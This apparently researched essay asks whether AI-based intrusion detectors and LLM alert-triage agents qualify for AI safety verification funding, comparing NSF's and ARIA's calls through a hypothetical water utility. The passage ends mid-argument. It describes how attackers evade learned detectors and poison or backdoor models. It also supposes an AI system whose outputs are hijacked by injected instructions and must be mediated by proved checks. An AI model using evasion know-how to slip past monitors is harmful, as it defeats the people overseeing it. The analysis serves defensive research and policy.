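# AI safety and cybersecurity: whether AI-based security tools belong in an AI safety verification programme

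## How AI-based security tools work, and what safety, security and verification mean

An AI-based security tool is a product that uses a learned model to detect, block or respond to attacks on computers or networks. Examples include malware scanners, phishing filters and intrusion detectors. Intrusion detectors watch network traffic or computer activity and raise an alarm when it looks like an attack. Many of these products have used machine learning for years, and security teams have recently added assistants built on large language models.

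AI safety research has become a field with its own funders, institutes and laws. Part of the field is verification, which means producing evidence, by proof or systematic testing, that a system meets a stated requirement. A malware scanner that uses a neural network is an AI system, and its failures can do harm, so a researcher who wants to verify one could plausibly apply to an AI safety programme for funding. People disagree about whether the programme should fund this work. Some would include these tools because they are AI systems that others depend on. Some would leave them to computer security, an older field with its own methods and budgets. Others would decide by what the tool can do when it is wrong, so a detector that can shut down a factory would qualify, but one that can only send an email would not. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "safety" and "security"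 to mean different things.

### A detector in a water utility

An imaginary water utility runs a treatment works and several pumping stations. A small industrial computer at each station, the pump controller, starts and stops the pumps and sets their speed. Operators in a control room read the pressures and send commands over the utility's network. Engineers call such equipment operational technology, meaning computing that monitors or controls physical things, unlike the office computers that handle invoices. The utility has bought an intrusion detector and placed it where traffic between the control room and the controllers passes. The detector has a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

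The detector first needs a device on the network to copy each packet, the small unit into which computers split their messages. In *Kitsune* (2018), for example, an academic intrusion detector, one component acquires the raw packets, another parses them for details such as arrival time, size and network addresses, and a feature extractor turns those details into a list of *n* numbers, written as a vector *x*. The numbers mostly describe the recent pattern of traffic. For the utility, they might include how many messages a given machine has sent in the past second, their average size, and how regular the gaps between them are. Later steps have no access to anything the features leave out. If the list holds sizes and timings but no commands, an intruder who takes over an operator's computer and sends a well-formed order to run a pump at full speed produces much the same numbers as the operator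 would.

Next, a model turns *x* into a single score, *f(x)*. Kitsune does this with a set of autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary traffic rebuilds ordinary traffic well and strange traffic badly, so the size of its error can measure how strange the traffic is. The software flags the traffic if *f(x)* is at or above a threshold, τ.

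One simple way to choose the threshold τ is to use the highest score that appeared during training on traffic assumed to be clean. Lowering τ catches more attacks but raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless events that the detector wrongly flags. If the scores of attacks and harmless traffic overlap, no threshold can eliminate both missed attacks and false alarms. Because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks, even a low false positive rate can mean that most alarms are false.

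What follows a flag depends on what the utility has connected to the detector. Suppose it could buy any of these versions, identical up to this point:

- (a) The detector can only alert staff, who look into the matter and decide what to do.
- (b) The detector can block traffic, dropping whatever comes from the suspected machine.
- (c) The detector can cut off a pump controller from the network, so that nobody, intruder or operator, can send it commands. The pump then carries on with its last instruction or drops into a preset state, according to how the engineers set it up.

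All the versions use the same model and threshold and have the same error rates. A false positive wastes a few minutes of somebody's time under (a) and may block a legitimate command under (b). Under (c), it means the control room loses control of a working pump. When any version misses an attack, no alarm sounds, no traffic stops, and the intruder carries on.

Official advice for such sites cautions much more strongly against (b) and (c) than against (a). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, recommends limiting AI's active control of the plant unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such plants. This voluntary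 guidance also favours designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving it a standing connection back in. Version (a) easily fits that design. The other two need a route by which the detector's output can change what happens on the plant network, and an intruder may be able to use that route too.

### Signatures, anomalies and classifiers

Signature matching, an older detection method than machine learning, compares traffic or files with a list of known patterns, such as a string of bytes from a particular virus or a telltale sequence of requests. A person wrote each pattern, so a person can see why an alarm went off. But nobody can write a signature for an attack that nobody has seen, and a slightly altered version of a known attack may not match the old pattern.

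Signatures produce false alarms, as machine learning does. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity behind it is legitimate in that setting. For example, if an engineer at the utility scans the network every month for faulty devices, each scan will match a rule for hostile scanning.

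Anomaly detection, the method Kitsune uses, fits a model to normal traffic and flags departures from it. It needs no examples of attacks, so it can catch new ones. But it can also raise false alarms when a burst main, a new make of pump or a public holiday produces traffic unlike the training data, and it may miss an intruder who keeps to ordinary volumes and hours. If an intruder was already in the network when the utility recorded the training data, the intruder's traffic is part of the baseline.

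In supervised classification, developers train the model on labelled examples of attacks and harmless events, and the score estimates how likely a new event is to be an attack. This tends to work well on attacks that resemble the labelled ones, but less well under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. A water utility is likely to have that problem from the first day. Few utilities have recorded attacks on their own pumps, so the vendor has to use examples from other networks. Commercial products often combine the methods, and all of them are open to evasion, in which an attacker changes an attack so that the detector classifies it as harmless.

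### Language-model agents behind the detector

Alerts go to a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems. At the first stage, triage, someone closes each alert or passes it up for a closer look. Large centres process tens of thousands of alerts a day, as Tsegai and colleagues note, and only a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed break-ins. In 2026 language-model agents do some of this sifting. An agent reads an alert, searches the logs for related activity, chooses its next search based on the results, and returns a verdict with reasons. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes an industry moving from chatbots that answer an analyst's questions towards more autonomous agents. The agent usually investigates a detector's alerts and does not replace the detector.

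To test such agents, Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack in several phases, and gave the agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them connected with the attack. They tried five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all on the same underlying model. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. The search records help explain why. When a search returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts under investigation, although an empty result doesn't rule out an attack. Asking an agent to review its own verdict made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and overturned 79 right ones. The team then built a design with separate agents to gather evidence, challenge the proposed verdict and judge, and it required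 stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. This design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts.

That is a large improvement, but the 3.1% figure should not be generalised far beyond this benchmark. The team tested the new design on the same alerts it had drawn its lessons from. Also, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors, which never fired on harmless activity in the sample. Someone who knew this in advance could have escalated every alert from those two rules, ignored the rest, and caught more of the attack than the new design did, with no false alarms. The failures in the agents' reasoning seem more likely to apply elsewhere.

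One common precaution is to let an agent read but not write. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a prototype of this kind. The agent can add background information to an alert, rank it, and recommend escalating or closing it, while a control layer blocks anything beyond reading and logs each decision. Its trial used six invented alerts, too few to assess performance. This arrangement stops an agent from shutting down a pump, but it gives less protection than it appears to, because closing an alert is also an action. If nobody reviews closed alerts, a read-only agent can let an attack through, and placing one after version (a) of the utility's detector means that a person no longer sees every alarm.

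Practitioners seem aware of this. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 members of security teams at 17 organisations. Most valued language models for reports and summaries, and a majority rejected them for detection and for analysing incidents. They had previously complained about false alarms, but now worried that everyone would miss an attack because everyone trusted the model. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some of the doubts about what the models can do concern versions that have since been surpassed. Better models will not remove the worry about trust, and may well increase it.

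Other teams have experimented with groups of agents that identify attacks together, act against them and check one another's work, according to *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft also lists automated lockdown, which is roughly version (c), as an opportunity for AI in incident response.

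### Accident, malice and the detector

Engineers have long used "safety" for machinery to mean freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment, whatever the cause. Security is the protection of a system and its data against people who deliberately attack it. Similarly, for industrial plants, CISA always uses "safety" on its own to mean physical safety, and "security" to mean the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. These definitions can overlap, so an attack that floods a pumping station is a failure of both safety and security.

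Much writing on AI instead separates safety from security by asking whether the harm was accidental or malicious. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) give the clearest statement of this test in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They consider an AI system safe if it avoids causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They consider it secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. If noise on the line garbles the message, a checksum, which is a short number computed from the message, will reveal the damage. But an eavesdropper can alter the message and recompute the checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against her. Because accidents and attacks require different tools,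 Lin and colleagues want researchers, funders and regulators to keep safety and security separate.

This is a sensible guide to choosing tools, but it works badly for sorting the failures of an intrusion detector. Suppose an intruder orders the utility's pumps to stop, and the detector misses it because the utility replaced its controllers last month and the traffic no longer resembles the training data. Lin and colleagues place distribution shift under safety, yet an intruder caused this harm deliberately. Their definition of AI security doesn't fit either, because it covers attacks on the AI system itself, and this intruder attacked the pumps without knowing the detector existed.

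An intruder who knows about the detector can space out the commands to keep the score under the threshold. This is evasion, which they place under security. The alarm log is as empty as before, and an investigator may never find out which of the two happened. False alarms have the same ambiguity. Version (c) may cut off a healthy controller because a storm produced odd readings, or because somebody sent junk traffic to provoke the cut-off. Either way, the pump can't be reached.

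Lin and colleagues treat safety and security as separate kinds of problem that can lead to each other. A security breach can cause a safety failure, as when a hijacked car crashes, and a safety flaw can give attackers an opening. This distinction is reasonable for most AI systems, such as a program that reads X-rays, which normally works without an adversary. It fits a detector less well, because every event a detector exists to catch comes from someone who means harm. Suppose a programmer's mistake makes Bob's software accept any code as genuine. The mistake is accidental, but it does no harm until Eve exploits it. Many of a detector's misses likewise come from accidental errors that do harm only when there is an attacker.

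The difficulty may soon have practical consequences. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a November 2026 trade-press report, describes a plan to revise NIST's guidance on handling computer incidents. The agency is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. If staff at the utility found a pump controller cut off for no obvious reason, they would have to find out whether someone had provoked the cutoff before they could tell which part applied.

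Asking about outcomes avoids this problem, because the detector's failure is then a safety matter if it leads to unacceptable harm, whoever or whatever caused the failure. But this test is broad. It would also make a padlock safety equipment if the door led to something dangerous enough, and a safety programme that included every such padlock would soon become a security programme.

### Security of AI, AI for security, and a question between them

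People who agree on the definitions can still misunderstand each other, because "AI" and "security" combine in more than one way. Security of AI means protecting an AI system against attackers, which at the utility means keeping intruders from stealing the detector's model, poisoning its training data or evading it. AI for security means using an AI system to protect something else, here the pumps. The safety of an AI system used for security is a separate question, which concerns whether the detector leads to unacceptable harm, either by doing its job or by failing at it. Even if nobody has managed to tamper with the detector and it catches nearly every attack, version (c) could still cut off pumps too readily to be tolerable.

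The draft Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues is the fullest official attempt to sort the field, though it does so a little differently. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk, to AI under three headings. "Secure" covers the protection of AI systems, their data and their supply chains. "Defend" covers the use of AI in cyber defence and the challenges this brings. "Thwart" covers resilience against attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing malicious emails. The utility's detector falls under Defend because it helps protect the pumps, and also under Secure because it is an AI system that needs protection itself.

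The draft dates from December 2025, and NIST took comments on it until the end of January 2026. The agency has since held three working sessions and given the project a new name. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project page, still showed the status "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November 2026, with the December draft as the current text. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which, MeriTalk explains, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

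None of the three headings is about physical harm from a defensive tool. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that using AI for defence may bring new risks, but they put all considerations beyond cybersecurity outside the Profile's scope. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) sets much the same limits in its scholarship scheme, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, where "CyberAI" means the use of AI in cybersecurity operations together with the security of AI systems. The Profile is a cybersecurity document and the scheme trains people for government jobs in AI and cybersecurity, so neither omission amounts to a finding that defensive tools are harmless. CISA, writing about physical plant, does list the risk that false alarms from AI can distract operators, cause needless shutdowns and contribute to safety incidents.

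### Proof, certified bound and systematic testing

Verifying anything requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. "Never cut off more than one pump controller at a time" works as a specification, but "Catch all attacks" does not, because nobody can write down the set of all attacks. Evidence that a system meets its specification comes in roughly three grades.

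The strongest method is proof, which shows by logic, without sampling, that the requirement holds for every input in a stated set *X*. For example, an engineer could prove that the software carrying out the cut-offs obeys the one-controller rule whatever score the model produces. The proof would treat *f(x)* as an arbitrary number and would not examine the neural network. The network would then lie outside the proof boundary, the line between the parts of a system that a proof covers and the parts that are trusted without proof. Such a proof would be worth having, but it would not show that any particular cut-off was justified.

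A certified bound is a guaranteed limit on some quantity, which for a learned detector is usually how far an input can move before the verdict changes. If the detector flags a piece of traffic *x*, the certificate gives a distance ε such that the detector also flags any altered version *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε. Some methods establish this by a mathematical proof about the network, while others guarantee it only with a stated probability. The bound's usefulness depends on the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and can do. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can change traffic by more than ε, or in ways that the distance does not measure.

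Systematic testing means running the system on cases chosen according to a plan and counting the failures, as Tsegai and colleagues did with their alerts. For industrial systems, CISA advises testing first on equipment set aside for tests, then on more realistic setups that include real hardware, and only then on the live system. If *n* independent cases, drawn from the same source as future ones, produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the true failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 0.05 near that value. For example, if 3,000 harmless sessions pass without a wrongful cut-off, the rate of wrongful cut-offs is below roughly one in a thousand, with the same confidence. The assumption most likely to fail is that future cases come from the same source, because new controllers change the source and attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

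A proof of something trivial can be less useful than a good test, even though proof is a higher grade of evidence. For example, a proof that version (a)'s software has no route to the pumps might be short and would permanently settle the question of wrongful cut-offs, but the utility would learn nothing about the attacks its detector misses.

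## What two verification programmes admit: the NSF and ARIA calls

Two public funders of programmes for verifying safe systems would treat the water utility's detector differently. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a call for research on systems with learned components, but excluded work on defending those systems against attackers. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious and risky research, started with safety guarantees for AI, moved to cybersecurity, and now funds software whose security rests on proofs that a computer can check. Neither funder wrote a rule specifically for AI-based security tools, so an applicant who wants to verify a detector has to work out whether the project qualifies from rules about learned components, attackers and evidence.

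### Learned components without attackers

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has long funded AI safety research, and Good Ventures, a private foundation. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over three years. Larger ones could get up to $1.5 million over four years, but had to include experiments on a real system. The last deadline passed in January 2024, and NSF now lists the programme as archived. The call is still useful because few funders have stated so precisely what they would and would not accept as AI safety research.

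NSF used "learning-enabled system" to mean any system with machine learning components embedded in it. Its examples came from medicine, criminal justice, finance, and autonomous and cyber-physical systems. Cyber-physical systems join computing to physical equipment, as the utility's pumping stations do. Cybersecurity was not among the examples, though NSF did not present them as a complete list.

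Applicants had to explain what the learned components did and why they suited the system. They had to state in plain English what safety meant for the system from end to end, why that property was critical, and which assumptions about the environment it depended on. They also had to propose a technique for establishing how far the system had the property, and a rigorous way of checking that the technique worked. Version (c) of the utility's detector, for example, can cut a pump controller off from the network. An applicant might have written that it wrongly does so in fewer than one in 10,000 harmless sessions, provided the utility changes its equipment only in listed ways. A general claim that the detector performs well would not have met these conditions.

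NSF conceded that verifying a learned component for all possible inputs may be difficult or impossible, and it did not insist on proof. It expected that researchers would often have to rely on data generated systematically from realistic but pessimistic conditions. It objected to the usual practice of scoring a model on one fixed test set, which gives little assurance about new conditions. It was also interested in silent failures, such as when a model reports high confidence on data unlike anything in its training. A detector fails in this way when it labels unfamiliar traffic as harmless with high confidence.

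So far an intrusion detector looks like a reasonable candidate, but NSF's exclusions make the case harder. NSF ruled out proposals that applied existing machine learning without addressing matters such as robustness, rare extreme events or changing conditions, and proposals that studied learned systems without also studying their safety. Those two exclusions would not be a problem for a serious applicant, but the other two might be.

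One covers proposals that increase safety mainly as a by-product of better scores on standard measures, such as accuracy. Accuracy and safety are fairly easy to separate in, say, a program that recommends films. They are more closely linked in a detector, because a missed attack may itself be the harm. But even in a detector, accuracy is a poor guide to safety. If ten sessions in a million are hostile, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.999% accurate. A new model can also improve its average by getting more easy cases right while missing the same dangerous ones. An applicant would have needed to identify the errors that lead to harm and set a limit on them.

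The remaining exclusion reads, "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope." On a narrow reading, NSF was excluding research on securing AI, but not research on using AI for security. A researcher could then still study how the utility's intrusion detector handles new equipment.

That reading depends on what counts as the system. NSF wanted end-to-end safety, which for the utility means the safety of the pumping stations and the people who drink the water, not just the quality of the score *f(x)*. But pumping stations with a learned detector are themselves a learning-enabled system, and the detector is there to secure them against adversaries. The exclusion seems to cover most research on detectors if the system includes the pumping stations. Treating the detector alone as the system makes the research eligible, but leaves the applicant with less to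 say about harm to people.

A false alarm can make version (c) cut off a healthy controller when no attacker is present, and limiting that risk is ordinary safety research by NSF's definition. Missed attacks are harder to fit under that definition because they always involve an attacker.

### The security side of NSF

A likely reason for excluding adversaries is that NSF already paid for security research elsewhere, notably through its long-running Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace programme. NSF also has a cybersecurity programme for scientists' computing infrastructure. Help Net Security's *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* (2026) reports a three-year, $896,000 grant from that programme to a project led by Anita Nikolich at the University of Illinois.

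Nikolich's project is about poisoned datasets and backdoored models, in which an attacker has planted hidden behaviour. It will pilot standard records of where a model or dataset came from and how people have altered it. It will also try out a new job, the AI assurance engineer, at a national supercomputing centre. Before a project goes live, the engineer will scan model files for malicious behaviour, check software for vulnerabilities, and review how much freedom AI agents have. Students will practise spotting poisoned data. The project will also introduce red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) to research computing.

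Nikolich worries about an AI system that gives a plausible but subtly wrong scientific answer. NSF's safety call was also meant to address silent errors of that kind. A proposal to make the model robust to data corrupted by a faulty sensor would have fitted that call, but the project supposes that somebody corrupted the data on purpose, so it belongs to cybersecurity. This division applies the accident-or-malice test to funding, which has some merit because reviewers who understand attackers read the proposals about attackers. The test suits detectors less well. A researcher who wants to know how often the utility's detector misses an intruder, whether the cause is changed traffic or a clever intruder, would have had to split the question between two programmes.

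### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme first set out to verify AI systems themselves. ARIA divided the work into three tracks, for mathematical tools, machine learning and real-world applications. Experts working with AI would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what must not happen there. An AI system would then supply a controller and a proof that the controller meets the specification within the model. The proof would take the form of a certificate that a small program can check quickly. A specification might cap the probability of harm, compared with what would happen if the controller did nothing. ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper, and hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only in this way.

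This plan allowed a neural network inside the proof boundary, because the certificate was about the controller's behaviour. If the programme had kept to the plan, version (c) of the utility's detector might have been a natural, though very difficult, test case.

In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine learning track, which was meant to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the AI capabilities the programme needed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than expected, so many of the capabilities ARIA was about to pay for seemed likely to arrive anyway. He told colleagues that the selection would more likely than not end with no winner, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop. ARIA ended the selection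 and moved the money to the mathematical tools.

Dalrymple's leading idea for showing what the tools could do was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once linked their sites with dedicated wires and now often use the internet, which exposes them to attack. General-purpose AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. Dalrymple therefore argued that protecting the public from AI includes hardening critical computer systems.

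The applications track changed next. ARIA had intended it to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, in settings that combined computing with physical equipment. One early team, for example, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from open release. ARIA let the existing projects finish, cancelled the next call for physical applications, and turned to cybersecurity.

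Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she gives two reasons for the change. Progress was fast, and she judged that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient by using AI to extend formal verification to larger and more varied systems, starting with cybersecurity and moving to physical systems later. The possible later applications she lists include water and wastewater operations.

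The plan still includes learned components. Ammann wants the programme's mathematical language to express neural networks, because some systems worth verifying contain them. The plan also includes monitors that compare incoming observations with a mathematical model of the environment and alert people to anomalies. Such a monitor would resemble the utility's detector, but it would use a model that people can inspect instead of a baseline learned from traffic. Several of the 22 theory projects listed for that track on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page concern learned systems directly. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey lead one on the logical foundations of verified machine learning, and Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford is working on formal certification of AI agents.

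AI used to be the thing under test, but in the cybersecurity work it writes the proofs, which are needed because attackers use AI. The resulting software need not contain any AI. ARIA has since moved the programme from a research area called "Mathematics for Safe AI" to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere", which seems a fair description of the change.

ARIA's reasoning is that secure software protects people from harm done with AI. A firewall with no learned part serves that purpose as well as a detector with one, and perhaps better, since people can prove more about it. It would therefore be a mistake to cite ARIA as having decided that AI-based security tools are AI safety.

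### What the £20 million buys

ARIA's cybersecurity call of 20 May, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million to test whether AI can make formal verification practical for cyber defence at scale. ARIA plans to fund three to six "blue teams", at roughly £2.5–3.5 million each, to build security-critical software and prove its main security properties. A separate red team will receive £2–3 million to try to break what they build.

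The teams work in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and proving a component. The red team, which can watch the work throughout, then attacks it for a week and writes a report. In the last week the blue team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA. The attacks are necessary because a proof removes bugs only relative to a specification. The specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit a real route of attack, and something in the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that the proof assumes to be correct, may fail in use. The approach has some precedent in an earlier US defence programme, where formally verified software held up against determined red teams on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

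ARIA wants components that guard a boundary or protect many other systems, have plausible adopters, and allow a meaningful security specification with machine-checkable evidence. It rejects projects that lack meaningful formal assurances, make vague or inflated claims, offer marginal defensive value, have no route to deployment, or produce only tools. It also warns that a proposal is unlikely to succeed unless AI is central to how the team works.

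A machine-checked proof is one in which a small, trusted program has verified every step. A team can therefore use an AI system to search for the proof without having to trust that system. Requiring such a proof is sensible for software that people can specify, but severe for learned detectors, which seldom come with one. Tsegai and colleagues tested alert-reading agents carefully, but a proposal resting on that kind of evidence would fail ARIA's requirement.

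ARIA's call also covers only part of cybersecurity. It focuses on what ARIA calls pure cyber, in which an attacker sends data that drives code into a state its designers did not intend. ARIA excludes social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, which it says other defences have to address. By the estimate ARIA uses, pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

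Much of the work of AI-based security tools is catching attacks that don't depend on a software flaw. A phishing filter looks for messages that deceive a person, which can succeed even if the mail software has no flaws. Similarly, when an intruder sends a well-formed order from an operator's account, the pump controller carries it out as designed. Proving the controller's code correct would not prevent this, and the utility bought a detector partly in the hope of catching such orders. ARIA's method is strongest where somebody can write down what the code should do, and people tend to use learned detectors where that isn't possible.

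ARIA planned to tell the first applicants its decisions by 31 July 2026. Its *Safeguarded AI* funding page says ARIA will announce the successful teams "in the coming months". The call for blue teams is now rolling. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gives 31 October as the cut-off for the next batch and 30 November as the date for telling applicants, and adds that ARIA may make no awards in a given round. Knowing the winners would help to settle how ARIA reads its own rules, because a funded project with a learned detector would be better evidence than an interpretation of the wording.

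### A proof around a classifier

The six example targets in ARIA's call are, for now, the best guide to what it admits. Three are software for secure network connections, and one is a proof checker. The other two deal with AI systems. One limits AI agents to the tools and files for which they hold unforgeable permissions. The other, which ARIA calls verified output mediation, requires everything an AI system produces to pass a series of checks before it can have any effect. None of the six involves proving anything about how a learned model behaves.

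Output mediation comes closest to the case of a detector. The outputs include text, calls to other software, and actuation requests, which are orders to do something in the physical world. The attacker may be the AI system itself, perhaps because someone has slipped hostile instructions into its input. The team has to prove that every output goes through the checks in the right order, that the system releases only outputs that pass them all, and that no output can bypass them. Some of the checks may be learned classifiers. ARIA explicitly puts their correctness outside the proof boundary, so the team doesn't have to prove that the classifiers judge outputs correctly.

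In symbols, if the checks are *c*₁ to *c*ₖ and *o* is an output, the theorem is

released(*o*) ⇒ *c*₁(*o*) = … = *c*ₖ(*o*) = pass.

The public would like released(*o*) ⇒ harmless(*o*), meaning that every released output is harmless. Establishing this requires showing that any output which passes all the checks is harmless, and that is a claim about the classifiers.

The narrower theorem is worth more when the classifier misses few harmful outputs. Suppose a single classifier wrongly passes a share β of the harmful outputs it sees, and a share *q* of harmful outputs bypass it. The share that gets out is *q* + (1 − *q*)β. The proof reduces *q* to zero but doesn't change β. If *q* is 5% and β is 1%, the proof cuts the share that gets out from about 6% to 1%. If β is 40% instead, the proof cuts it only from 43% to 40%.

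In these figures, *q* is a matter of chance, which is too optimistic. An attacker who knows of an unchecked route will use it every time, so *q* becomes 1 and even a perfect classifier stops nothing. The proof is therefore necessary against that attacker, though the classifier still has to be good.

At the utility, version (c)'s order to cut off a controller is an actuation request. Engineers could require every such order to pass two checks, that no other controller is already cut off and that an operator has approved the order. A proof that no order can bypass these checks would put a firm limit on the damage from false alarms, however bad the detector was.

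Mediation would do nothing about missed attacks, because it works on outputs and a detector that misses an attack produces no output to check. The utility could instead place the detector in the path of commands going to the pumps, so that no command reaches a controller until the detector has passed it. The proof would then show that no command can reach a controller without the detector seeing it. A harmful command that the detector misjudged as safe would still go through, and the utility would have accepted version (b)'s risk of blocking legitimate commands.

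### Five proposals under both calls

The table applies both sets of rules to five hypothetical proposals. The verdicts are interpretations of the published texts, not official rulings by NSF or ARIA. The NSF verdicts rest on the assumption that its call is still open.

| Proposal | NSF's safety call | ARIA's cybersecurity call |
|---|---|---|
| A more accurate malware classifier | Out: any safety is a by-product of accuracy | Out: no formal assurance |
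| A detector shown to keep working as ordinary traffic changes | Probably in, given a stated end-to-end safety property | Out if the evidence is testing alone |
| A detector hardened against evasion | Out: it secures a learned system against adversaries | Probably out: the usual evidence is not a machine-checked proof |
| A proved firewall with no learned part | Out: no learned component | In, if AI is central to producing the proof |
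| A learned detector inside a proved chain of checks | Possibly in, if the aim is to limit harm from the detector's mistakes | Probably in: close to the output mediation example |

The malware classifier fails both tests as it stands, but its developers could propose a different project based on it. Malware scanners sometimes quarantine harmless files. If one removed a file that the control room's software needed, the operators might be unable to monitor the pumps, even without an attack. A proposal to limit that kind of error, and to show that the limit holds after ordinary software updates, would have the sort of safety property that NSF wanted, even if the classifier's overall accuracy did not improve.

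A detector that copes with changing traffic is the best fit for NSF, which included safe generalisation to unfamiliar conditions among its notions of safety. Suppose the team lists twelve kinds of change, such as new controllers, a burst main or a public holiday, and wants to show for each that the detector wrongly cuts off a controller in fewer than one session in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, it needs about 30,000 independent harmless sessions of each kind with no wrongful cut-offs, or 360,000 in all. NSF also asked for methods that go beyond one problem, so results for a single utility would not have been enough. ARIA wanted proof, which no amount of testing can provide.

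The detector hardened against evasion has the weakest case for either programme, even though a competent intruder will try to evade detection. NSF's exclusion covers it on any reading, so it belongs with the security programmes. ARIA welcomes attackers but wants a proof first, and developers usually harden a detector by training it on altered attacks and then counting how many new ones get past. A team with a certified bound would have a better case. If a trusted checker could confirm the bound, the project would at least include a formal assurance, though ARIA would still judge whether the underlying threat model was realistic.

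The firewall example shows that the two funders use the word "AI" differently. NSF wanted AI in the finished system, while ARIA wants it used in making the system, and neither condition has much to do with how much harm the firewall prevents. Under ARIA's condition, a team that proved an excellent firewall correct by hand would probably lose to a team that had relied on AI for the proof.

Only the detector inside a chain of checks has a real chance with both NSF and ARIA, and the applicant would have to describe it differently to each. For NSF, the property might be that when the detector makes ordinary mistakes, the system never cuts off more than one controller at a time and rarely cuts off a healthy one. For ARIA, it would be that no cut-off order reaches a controller without passing every check, even if an intruder has taken over the detector. NSF might reject the ARIA description as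 security research, and ARIA would want more than test results to show that the system rarely cuts off healthy controllers.

Yet the central theorem could be the same in both applications. A proof of the one-controller rule holds whether a storm, a programming error or an intruder produced the detector's score, as long as the intruder cannot alter the checks. NSF's distinction between accidents and attacks matters a good deal in testing, because testers have to choose which cases to try, but it makes no difference to a proof that covers every case.

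## The case for counting AI-based security tools as AI safety

NSF excluded research on attackers from its 2023 AI safety call. In 2021, however, researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI had listed machine learning for cyber defence among AI safety problems, because AI systems run on computers that people can break into. Engineers who assess critical infrastructure argue for including security work because nobody can show that an insecure system is safe. A third argument is that a detector, whatever its purpose, is a learned system whose mistakes have serious consequences. These arguments rest on different premises and would justify including different tools, so a programme could accept one and reject the others.

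### Insecure computers around AI systems

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides machine learning (ML) safety research into four problems. Robustness means withstanding attackers and unusual events, monitoring means spotting hazards, and alignment means giving models goals that fit human values. The fourth problem, systemic safety, covers hazards in the setting where people use the models, and cybersecurity is one of its two main topics.

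Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI systems work alongside ordinary software, so an intruder who finds a flaw in that software may be able to take over the AI system without finding any fault in the model. Some models may be too dangerous to spread, so their owners need secure computers to keep them on. ML may also make attacks cheaper and faster, including attacks on power grids and other physical infrastructure. They therefore want researchers to use ML for defence. Their suggestions include detecting intruders, recognising disguised malicious code, noticing programs that send packets when they shouldn't, and repairing insecure software.

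The argument needs three premises:

1. Research counts as AI safety if it reduces serious harm that AI causes or makes more likely, even if it leaves the AI system itself unchanged.
2. Break-ins lead to such harm, because intruders can steal or hijack AI systems and because AI helps intruders attack everything else.
3. Learned detectors and similar tools make break-ins rarer or less damaging.

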